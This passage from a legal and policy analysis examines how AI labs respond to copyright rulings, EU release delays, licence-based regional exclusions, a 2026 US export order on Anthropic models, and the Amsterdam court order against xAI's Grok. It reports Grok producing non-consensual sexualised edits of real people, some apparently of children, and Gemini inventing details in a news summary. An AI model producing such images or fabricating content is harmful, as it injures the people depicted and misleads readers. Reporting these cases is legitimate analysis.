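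Szpunar's main concern is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches current web pages and uses them to write its answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would find an infringement if the chatbot gets an article unlawfully, for example by going around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

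Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented this as a defeat for Google, but Like Company's example may fail the test. Someone asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the summary included a 25-metre pool, its measurements and public criticism of the plan, none of which were in the article. A mostly invented answer can hardly replace the original, though it may harm the publisher in other ways.

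Google could comply with such a ruling in the EU alone. Gemini fetches the article again for each question, so Google could shorten its answers or leave out a publisher's pages for users there without changing the model's weights. Changing Gemini in only one member state would not be enough, because the Court's interpretation of EU law binds judges in all of them.

The dispute about weights may stay open. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training outside the EU and the status of a trained model, but Szpunar treats both as hypothetical and says that some of his views on such matters are provisional. At the hearing, he had compared a model to a book that someone copies in one country and distributes in another. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* describes this line of questioning as problematic. If the comparison holds, selling a model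 in Europe could infringe copyright regardless of where the lab trained it.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* takes the narrower view that the law of the place of copying governs, even if the model is later sold in the EU. That view works well for the copying done for training, but it does not settle what happens when the model contains the work, because loading such a model onto a German server may be a new act of copying in Germany. In Suno's case, the Munich judges refused to refer this question to the EU Court of Justice, saying that earlier EU rulings had made the law clear enough. The disagreement between London and Munich, and the length of Szpunar's discussion, suggest that the law is still unclear.

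### The American rulings and Anthropic's settlement

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping more than seven million pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the thirteen authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books even if it doesn't copy the originals.

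Neither ruling binds other judges. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of a company that trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters's material, but the tool was not generative.

Anthropic then settled the claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, SKW Schwarz reports, and it covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. The possible damages explain why Anthropic would pay so much even though it had won on training. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic paid about 2% of the maximum.

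The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Blocking American users would not satisfy that term, because the files served the whole company. But Anthropic did not have to retrain or withdraw any model, and it received no licence for future training. Authors could claim only for books registered with the US Copyright Office, which excluded many foreign titles.

The settlement is weak evidence that litigation changed how Anthropic gets its books. The company began buying printed books in bulk, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages in 2024, before the authors sued that August. Alsup wrote in his decision that Anthropic had become less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons. The prospect of lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but the ruling approved a practice that already existed.

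A lab that follows Alsup's ruling could still lose in Munich. Even if it bought every book, scanned it lawfully and trained in California, its weights would infringe in Germany if they could reproduce a novel. A lab could meet both rulings with one worldwide standard by buying its data and removing memorised passages. It could still lose under Chhabria's theory, because a model that memorises nothing can still flood the market with competing works.

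### What the companies changed

Some of the responses below concern related cases, which are better documented than the responses to the European judgments.

| Company and case | Documented change | Who it applied to | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI (Getty) | Blocked certain prompts | Users of its own service, not people running downloaded weights | Ordinary moderation |
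| OpenAI (GEMA) | None clearly due to the ruling; it appealed | No one | Its limits on lyrics are older than the case |
| Suno (GEMA) | None documented in direct response; licence from BMG within three weeks | Not limited to Germany | Suits by American record companies |
| Suno (Warner Music) | Licence in November 2025, with a promise to replace existing models with licensed ones | Users everywhere | Suits by Universal and Sony |
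| Udio, another music generator (Universal) | Licence in October 2025; stopped downloads of songs | Users everywhere | Move to a new subscription service |
| Anthropic (music publishers) | Agreed to keep its lyric filters and apply them to new models | Not limited to one country | It already had the filters |
| Anthropic (*Bartz*) | Paid, and agreed to destroy pirated files | The company's own data | It was already buying books |
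| Meta (*Kadrey*) | None documented | No one | It won on training |
| Google (Like Company) | None documented | No one | The Court has not ruled |

Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. Anthropic agreed to maintain the filters that restrict lyrics in its models' answers, and that agreement became a court order in January 2025. Two months later, the judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics.

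OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited reproducing full lyrics by May 2024, six months before GEMA sued, but GEMA still obtained them. In September 2026 an anonymous commenter on TechnoLlama reported trying for an hour to get copyrighted lyrics out of ChatGPT and failing. One person's attempt proves little, and a better filter would not satisfy the order about storage. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for all users in February 2026, three months after the ruling. OpenAI regularly retires old models and said few people still chose this one, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

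Suno made the clearest promise to withdraw a model in its deal with Warner, which settled an American suit. Licensing also tends to lead companies to offer one product worldwide, since a company that has paid for songs has no reason to train a second model without them. GEMA's licensed dataset contains about 178,000 sound files. But performers may not benefit much. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal, alleging that the labels made AI deals without paying or informing the musicians on the recordings.

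In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of copyright scholars warns that a hasty judgment in Like Company's case could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. Large labs can afford such licences more easily than European start-ups.

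None of these cases has produced a documented regional block. ChatGPT stayed available in Germany after the lyrics ruling. While an appeal is pending, a lab has little reason to build a German version that a higher court could make unnecessary. GEMA can try to enforce the Suno order before the appeal ends, but under German procedure it would normally have to provide security first, and it would owe Suno compensation if the judgment were overturned.

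## Models released late or not at all in Europe

Labs have often launched a model in the United States first and in Europe later or not at all. A late launch is a kind of regional version that takes little work. The lab only has to leave Europe off the list of places where people can sign up, instead of training a second model or writing a filter.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often models are released late or not at all in the EU and the UK. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each late or missing release.

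### How many models came late

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases that came late or never | about 26% | about 15% |

GovAI looked for the cause in 68 cases. That total makes sense only if it counts the EU and the UK separately, since 41 EU cases and 26 UK cases add up to 67, and rounding can explain the remaining one. A model released late in both places is therefore counted twice, so the 68 cases could involve as few as 41 models.

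GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. In nine others (13%), the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready, and three cases fell in neither group. If that 82% share holds in each market, regulation was the main reason that about 9% of all releases were delayed or blocked in the EU, and 6% in the UK. Markeviciute attributes every late release to EU data protection rules, writing in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that they left 11% of releases delayed or blocked.

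Europeans rarely had to wait for the strongest model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Britons never did, but users in the EU waited 71 days in spring 2024 for Claude 3 Opus, then the top model, to appear in Anthropic's web app. Developers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's API as soon as Americans could. An objection to how Anthropic had trained the model would have applied to the API as well as the app, so the obstacle was probably the consumer service. A lab that runs a public web app has to handle age requirements, notices and erasure requests for each user, while a business that buys API access takes on much of that work for its own customers.

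Meta's high rate has at least two plausible explanations. First, Meta wanted to train on its European users' posts but had paused that plan at the Irish regulator's request. Second, it gave its Llama weights away, so it lost little direct revenue by leaving Europe out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic lose subscriptions. In the earlier algebra, V (the value of the strict market) is small for a free model, so even a modest compliance cost can make staying out the best choice. Meta's rate also raises the average. If Meta made a fifth of the 375 releases, for example, the other three companies' combined rate in the EU would be about 7%.

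Late releases became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that the companies had built compliance teams and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Several models in those months, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, went only to chosen organisations, so most American hospitals and banks could not use them either, and European ones needed an invitation.

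The result also depends on what counts as a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the date a particular group can use it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Claude 3 Opus reached developers in the EU on time but everyone else there 71 days late.

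### Why the causes are uncertain

A company's public explanation is often the only direct evidence of why it held a model back. SpaceWar (2024) reported that in July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "unpredictable" regulation. That description does not identify a particular law. When Meta excluded Europeans from Llama 4 the next year, IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* assumed that the AI Act was the reason. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model and considers data protection the main barrier, especially for images, audio and live video.

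Companies also have a motive to blame regulators. A lab that is short of chips, or whose product works badly in Polish, looks better if it attributes a delay to the GDPR. When a lab gives no reason, researchers have to infer one from the timing and from what regulators were doing. Taylor Wessing (2024) described the position on one delayed OpenAI feature as "somewhat ambiguous" and suggested that the ambiguity might be why the company released it across the EU that October.

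GovAI's main conclusion would hold despite many errors, though, because regulation would still account for more than half of the 68 cases if the researchers had misjudged 21 of the 56 they attributed to it. A bias in the same direction across all 56 would be a more serious problem, and it could arise because companies share an interest in blaming regulators.

Even a perfect record of these causes would not show how much lawsuits matter. GovAI groups the text of a law, a regulator's request, a formal investigation and the fear of a fine together under regulation. A lawsuit usually enforces an existing rule, so a lab that holds back a model because of the GDPR may be reacting to the rule, to the threat of a lawsuit under it, or to both. Meta's 2024 pause followed both Noyb's complaints and the Irish regulator's request, and the release dates fit either cause equally well. To separate the causes,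 a researcher would need to compare similar labs under the same law, only some of which had been sued. The dataset also lacks the best-documented court action over European training data, the Irish regulator's application against X, because GovAI left out xAI.

### Caution or bargaining

Google began showing AI-written summaries above its American search results in May 2024 and planned to bring them to more than 100 countries, while Europeans still got a list of links. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers believed companies such as Google, Apple and Meta were slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies replied that they were being prudent.

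Release dates cannot show whether a lab delayed a European launch out of caution or to bargain with lawmakers. A cautious lab expects regulators to explain the rules, while a bargaining lab expects its absence to make lawmakers soften them. Either change would make compliance cheaper. Suppose waiting costs 25 and each lab expects the cost of compliance to fall from 60 to 30. Both gain 5 by waiting, and both will launch when the regulators act.

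A lab that delays out of caution has specific questions for the regulator and launches soon after getting answers, while a lab that delays to gain bargaining power has more reason to publicise the delay and tie it to a pending bill. By that measure, Meta's training pause looks mostly like caution, because the regulator had asked for it and Meta went ahead once it had an answer. Meta's motive for withholding multimodal Llama is harder to judge, because it announced the decision publicly, complained about regulation in general, and kept the restriction for later versions.

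In June 2026 Apple, which GovAI does not cover, said it would launch its AI version of Siri without including iPhones and iPads in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest platforms. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple says regulators rejected every proposal it made, and that Apple gives no date for an EU launch. Apple and the regulators were clearly negotiating, so bargaining partly explains the delay, but this does not show that Apple could have launched legally and chose not to.

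TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, and Noyb responded that developers should build products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. On that view, a late launch can mean the rules are working, if the lab uses the time to add protections. The delay to Meta's training did bring Europeans a better objection form. But a launch date alone is not enough to tell whether a product improved during the delay. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, asks policymakers to take delays into account when they design and enforce AI rules.

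### Britain and the EU as a comparison

The UK and the EU have nearly the same data protection law, and the same companies make decisions about the same models in both markets at the same time, so comparing the two comes close to a natural experiment. The UK had fewer late releases, at 7% against 11% in the EU overall and 15% against 26% for Meta. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower answers there about how the law applies to training.

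The gap between the EU and the UK is about 15 releases. If every model that came late to the UK also came late to the EU, 26 were late in both, and differences in enforcement cannot explain those delays. The law that the two share might explain them, or the labs may not have been ready. OpenAI's video generator Sora is one example. It launched elsewhere in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

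For the 15 or so others, enforcement is a good explanation but not the only plausible one. The EU also has the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, which do not apply in Britain. It has 24 official languages, and GovAI lists language support among the other causes of delay. Ireland helps test the language explanation, because it is in the EU and most people there speak English. If a lab sells a model in the UK but withholds it from Ireland as well as Poland, translation is probably not the reason. Market size gives labs more reason to release in the EU than in the UK, since the EU has more than six times as many people.

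Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models excluded companies based in the EU but not those based in Britain, which is another sign that the wording of data protection law is not the only factor.

The two regimes have moved closer on AI training. In October 2026 the UK's Information Commission, the data protection regulator, announced commitments from the largest AI developers and published a list of what it expects from them. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds it broadly in line with the European Data Protection Board's guidance, with differences over practical detail, documentation and sensitive data. On that last point the Board has published draft guidelines on web scraping. It would let a lab that collects some sensitive data by accident escape the GDPR's general prohibition if four conditions hold:

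- the processing resembles what a search engine does
- the lab did not intend to collect such data
- it was genuinely hard to know beforehand whether the scraping would capture any
- the lab takes measures to stop the data from spreading

This is the search engine reasoning that the Cologne judges used for Meta, with more conditions. If slow guidance caused many of the EU's extra delays, the gap with Britain should now shrink. The AI Act could widen it again. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcing the act may create new barriers. Their data end two months before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models.

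### Withholding a model by contract

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can refuse European customers when they sign up, but one that publishes the weights can't screen people who later get copies from others. Meta and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, have therefore written regional limits into their licences.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* gives developers the right to use, copy and modify the models, released in September 2024, but requires them to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Both that policy and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withhold the rights to multimodal models from any "individual domiciled in" the EU and any "company with a principal place of business in" it. Europeans could still use Llama 3.2's text-only models, but all the Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the clause covers the whole family.

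End users are exempt. A person in Lyon may chat with an assistant built on Llama 4 but may not download the model to build one. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also allows a company based outside the EU to sell Europeans products that contain the models, and to have developers in its EU office work on them, though those developers may not use the models for their own projects. A non-EU subsidiary of a European company may use the models too, as long as its European parent takes no part in the development or distribution.

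Tencent instead restricted its models by territory. Its January 2025 licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025). Tencent (2025) repeated the wording in September for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0. The sentence includes no reason for the exclusion. All three places have active data protection regulators, but so do Canada and Brazil, which Tencent did not exclude.

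The table compares how the two companies' terms treat the same people.

| Who wants to use the model | Llama 4 | Hunyuan Image 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up in Berlin | No | No |
| A start-up in London | Yes | No |
| An American company's engineers in Berlin | Yes, for work | No |
| An American company selling a finished product in Germany | Yes | No |

Meta's clause does little to protect Europeans, since an American firm may still offer them the model even though a German firm may not. It makes more sense as protection for Meta. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market can pass a provider's duties to whichever company builds the model into a product and sells it there. Tencent's wording seems to fit that rule, but Meta's may not, because Meta expressly allows some companies to take its models into the EU.

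Neither company can easily enforce these limits. Meta had the platform Hugging Face put a barrier on the download pages for Llama 3.2, with a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU", as Durner recorded at the time in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. But someone in the EU could still get the file from a colleague in Zurich. Meta also tells developers that it cannot see what they type into a model they run themselves, so it would not learn of a breach that way. It might notice a commercial product, because the licence requires developers to display the words "Built with Llama", but a firm that ignores one term may well ignore the other.

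If Meta or Tencent sued a European user, the legal basis would be uncertain. Tencent treats any use of a model as acceptance of its terms, but a user in Munich could argue that, under those same terms, the agreement does not apply there. The company could then claim copyright in the weights. However, EU copyright protects an author's own creative choices, and a training program, not a person, sets the values of the weights. A lab could therefore have no copyright in its weights, even if they contain an unlawful copy of someone else's song.

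The licences still affect European businesses that follow the terms, though they make little difference to a student using a copied file. A German carmaker's lawyers will probably not approve a model that the company has no permission to use, and cloud providers based in the EU have the same problem if they want to host it.

Meta may not need such clauses for its newest models. It now sells access to its Muse family through its own API, where it can refuse customers directly. When Meta announced Muse Wonder in October 2026, it did not say whether it would publish the weights. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) points out this omission and adds that the answer decides how Meta files the model in Europe.

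### When the United States barred foreigners

In June 2026 a US order cut off Europeans, along with everyone else, from two models already on sale. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day.

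American citizens lost access although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Blocking foreign countries would have let in a French engineer in San Francisco and shut out an American in Paris, because an internet address shows roughly where somebody is but not their nationality. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If 100 million of Fable's users were foreign nationals, even a test that caught 99% of them would have let a million through.

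In the earlier algebra, D, the cost of keeping two versions, was very high on the evening of 12 June because the order divided people by nationality and gave Anthropic no time, not because the model was harder to split than others. A lab can block a country quickly, but checking nationality takes longer. With several months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have hired a company to check passports, as OpenAI hired Yoti to check ages in Italy. The order came from Anthropic's own government, so the company had none of the usual doubts about jurisdiction or enforcement, and ignoring it would have been reckless.

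A total shutdown also gave every American customer a reason to complain to Washington, which again raises the question of whether Anthropic was bargaining. The company openly disagreed with the order. But the order took effect immediately and applied to staff, which is enough to explain what the company did.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic could manage this restriction because checking a list of organisations is far easier than checking the nationality of every user. OpenAI also worked with a list. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model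 to US only* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes a limited release confined to the United States.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Its letter ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected American organisations (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic said it would work with the government on access for its foreign partners. The EU did not get access to Anthropic's most powerful model until September (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

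No court was involved. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* lists the measure as an export ban by the executive branch, and Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Bove reports that the company offered to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Any safeguard from those tests could reach users in every country, so a rule aimed at foreigners may change the product for Americans too.

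Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to determine their users' nationality. The next such order will be much easier to obey for a lab that builds these controls, and the lab could cut off only foreign nationals.

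## Grok's image editing: from a country-by-country block to an order with wider reach

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. xAI faced a similar problem in 2026, when a Dutch judge prohibited its chatbot, Grok, from editing photos to undress people who live in the Netherlands. Grok cannot tell from a photo where a person lives.

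People can use Grok through its own app, on grok.com, or on the social network X. On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users could have Grok edit pictures on X. Many asked it to show women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or even less clothing, and the edited pictures appeared on X.

### Counting the images

The most quoted figure, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. According to PPC Land (2026), the group sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised and 101 as probably showing children in a sexualised way. Applying those shares to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million and 23,000.

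The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point because the sample is so large. The figure for children is much less certain because it depends on 101 images, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. The classification, which relied partly on AI, adds further error. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or find out whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million therefore includes some pictures that nobody would object to. The New York Times (2026) counted more cautiously and still found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the posts it reviewed.

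Deleting the images afterwards was slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X.

### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, but this only stopped free users from asking Grok for a picture in a public reply. According to TechSpot (2026), they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the app, and xAI had not changed Grok's own app. Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok.

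On 14 January X's safety team announced two more measures, both quoted by DW. The first stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users. The second was a geoblock that would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

News reports often treated X's two restrictions as one. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described the limit on editing as applying only where the law forbids such pictures. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article, distinguishes the two and is one of the few accounts to say that X blocked the edited images worldwide. Under X's wording, a user in a country with no relevant law could not have the Grok account undress an actress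 in a photograph, but could ask it for a new picture of her in a bikini.

The geoblock also left X to decide which countries' laws forbid such a picture. This is hard because a law may punish sharing an image but not creating it, or cover nudity but not swimwear. X applied the block in Britain, among other places.

Neither measure mentioned Grok's own app, and neither worked well at first. The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button. The next day The Guardian reported that it had been able to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and to post them on X. xAI later said it had tightened its limits again on 20 January for users worldwide.

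### The Amsterdam order

*Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that combats online sexual abuse, decided to sue because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. On 4 February it demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from undressing people in images. The companies did not reply until 6 March, after Offlimits had started urgent proceedings. Their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still made intimate images of real people without consent.

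Three days later Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and got back a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had agreed. xAI answered that the version of Grok inside X had refused the same prompts when the company tried them. The judge still doubted the safeguards, partly because xAI had contradicted itself, saying that Grok could not produce sexual images of children but also that no technical measure could guarantee full compliance. The company had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids them. Its January measures apparently did not cover the standalone app.

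The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (26 March 2026) relies on the GDPR for images of real people, because Grok processes their faces, which are personal data, without permission. The GDPR does not cover sexual images of children who do not exist, so for those the judge relied on Dutch tort law, which requires people to meet unwritten standards of proper conduct.

xAI argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The judge did not decide whether xAI was liable for the images. xAI controls what Grok can do, and the judge considered that enough to order it to prevent them.

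The reasoning on jurisdiction is weaker. The GDPR lets people sue where they live, and the judge treated Offlimits, a foundation, as such a person, although the GDPR protects only the personal data of human beings. A higher court might prefer to base jurisdiction on the harm to people in the Netherlands.

The orders differ for each of the three defendants.

| Defendant | What it must stop |
|---|---|
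| X.AI LLC (California), which makes Grok | Undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their express permission; making or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company (Dublin), which runs X in the EEA and the UK | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaks either prohibition |
| X Corp (Texas), which runs X elsewhere | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok undresses people who live in the Netherlands |

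Each company must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. Each owes €100,000 for every day it breaks the order, up to €10 million.

Under a daily penalty, xAI owes the same amount for a day whether its filter lets through one picture or a thousand. Suppose that users around the world ask Grok 2,000 times a day to undress somebody who lives in the Netherlands, and that a filter stops 99.9% of the requests. The chance of a day without a failure is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. xAI would break the order on roughly six days out of seven and, if Offlimits could prove each failure, would reach the maximum total penalty in less than four months. Removing the function would be safer for xAI than filtering it.

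### Does the ban apply worldwide?

Offlimits (2026) says xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. The table compares this view with the prohibition on undressing.

| Who asks Grok | Who is in the photo | Does the order forbid the image? | Would blocking Dutch users prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in Rotterdam | A woman who lives in Utrecht | Yes | Yes |
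| A user in Dallas | A woman who lives in Utrecht | Yes | No |
| A user in Rotterdam | A woman who lives in Boston | No | Yes |
| A user in Dallas | A woman who lives in Boston | No | No |

Blocking the function in the Netherlands would not satisfy the part of the order in the second row. To comply while still letting users undress images of people who live elsewhere, xAI would have to know where each person in a photo lives. It could ask the user, but people who want to undress a stranger have reason to lie. It could identify faces and look up addresses, but that would take a database like the one for which European authorities fined Clearview. It could require proof of consent, since the order allows images made with express permission, but it would need that proof for everyone shown. The practical choice is to change the function for all users or break the order.

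Offlimits is right about that effect, but the judge did not ban the function worldwide. Offlimits had asked for a prohibition covering people in the Netherlands "in any event", which left room for a wider one. The Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), omits those words from the order and dismisses the rest of the claim. If xAI could reliably recognise Dutch residents, it could let Grok undress people living elsewhere without owing Offlimits anything.

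The judge also limited the order against X Corp, a Texan company that does not offer X in the Netherlands. If X Corp helps to spread in America an undressed picture of a Dutch resident, the harm still occurs in the Netherlands, so the judge claimed jurisdiction over it. The judge claimed no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional children that X Corp distributes outside the country, which offend Dutch standards but have no real victim.

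That part would be difficult to enforce if X Corp refused, because American courts are wary of foreign orders that restrict speech. An order against the Dublin company would be much easier to enforce, but that company does not run X in America.

### What happened after the order

Dutch procedure normally allows four weeks for an appeal against an interim judgment. There are no public reports of an appeal or of any penalty payments. There are also none of a change to Grok that xAI attributes to the order, so the order's effect on the product is hard to establish. The worldwide limits that xAI described to the judge date from January, before Offlimits sent its first letter.

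The best evidence of what Grok could still do comes from Minnesota. On 7 May 2026 the state's governor signed a law that bars companies from letting others access, download or use "nudify" tools, which realistically show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and warned that penalties could reach $500,000 per violation.

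By the time a federal judge considered the case, xAI had switched off the function for users in Minnesota. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that moderation of their image-editing prompts rose by more than 10%. xAI would have had nothing to switch off if the limits in force elsewhere had already blocked everything the state forbids, so Grok was evidently still making some of the images Minnesota forbids for users in other places four months after the Amsterdam order.

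This does not prove that xAI was defying the Dutch judge, because Minnesota's law may be broader than the Dutch order. xAI complains that the law covers pictures without nudity, satire and images made with consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts part of the first point in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which says that the law covers a picture that puts a fully clothed person into Speedos. The Dutch order applies only to sexual imagery and allows for consent.

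The state's memorandum also argues that obeying the law would burden xAI little, because an xAI witness had said that the company could deactivate the feature selectively. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, noting that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that serious losses were likely. A lab that can easily build a regional version (a low D in the earlier algebra) will find it harder to persuade a court that a local rule does it irreparable harm.

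xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). While that lasts, the law no longer requires xAI to treat users in Minnesota differently.

The changes since January follow the usual pattern for filters, with some for everyone and some for one place.

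| When (2026) | What changed | For whom | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children, by xAI's account | No country limit reported | Such images are illegal almost everywhere |
| 9 January | Image generation through the Grok account only for paying users | No country limit reported | Public outcry; paying users are easier to trace |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothes through the Grok account | All users | National blocks, investigations and publicity together |
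| 14 January | No generating of such images | Places where they are illegal | Local laws |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on images of real people | Worldwide, by xAI's account | Reports that the earlier limits had failed |
| August | Nudification switched off | Minnesota | The state's law |

### Investigations and other lawsuits

Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, had already opened an investigation into X in January. On 26 January the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, extending a case against X that dated from December 2023. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it brought Grok's functions to the EU. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than Offlimits can collect. Both laws concern the service X provides in Britain or the EU, so X could try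 to comply by making regional changes.

Victims have sued as well. Five children brought a class action in California, alleging that people used Grok to turn their photographs into sexual abuse material, and two Arkansas families have made similar claims about their daughters. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has sued xAI over fake sexualised images of herself. Her High Court claim tests whether a developer is liable for what its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*), a question the Amsterdam judge left open.

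xAI has a different answer to it. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first time it had taken a user to court over this, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases. The most that all three companies could owe Offlimits in penalties is €30 million, so the order's cost to Musk's companies lies mainly in what it would make them change.

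### The EU ban on nudification tools

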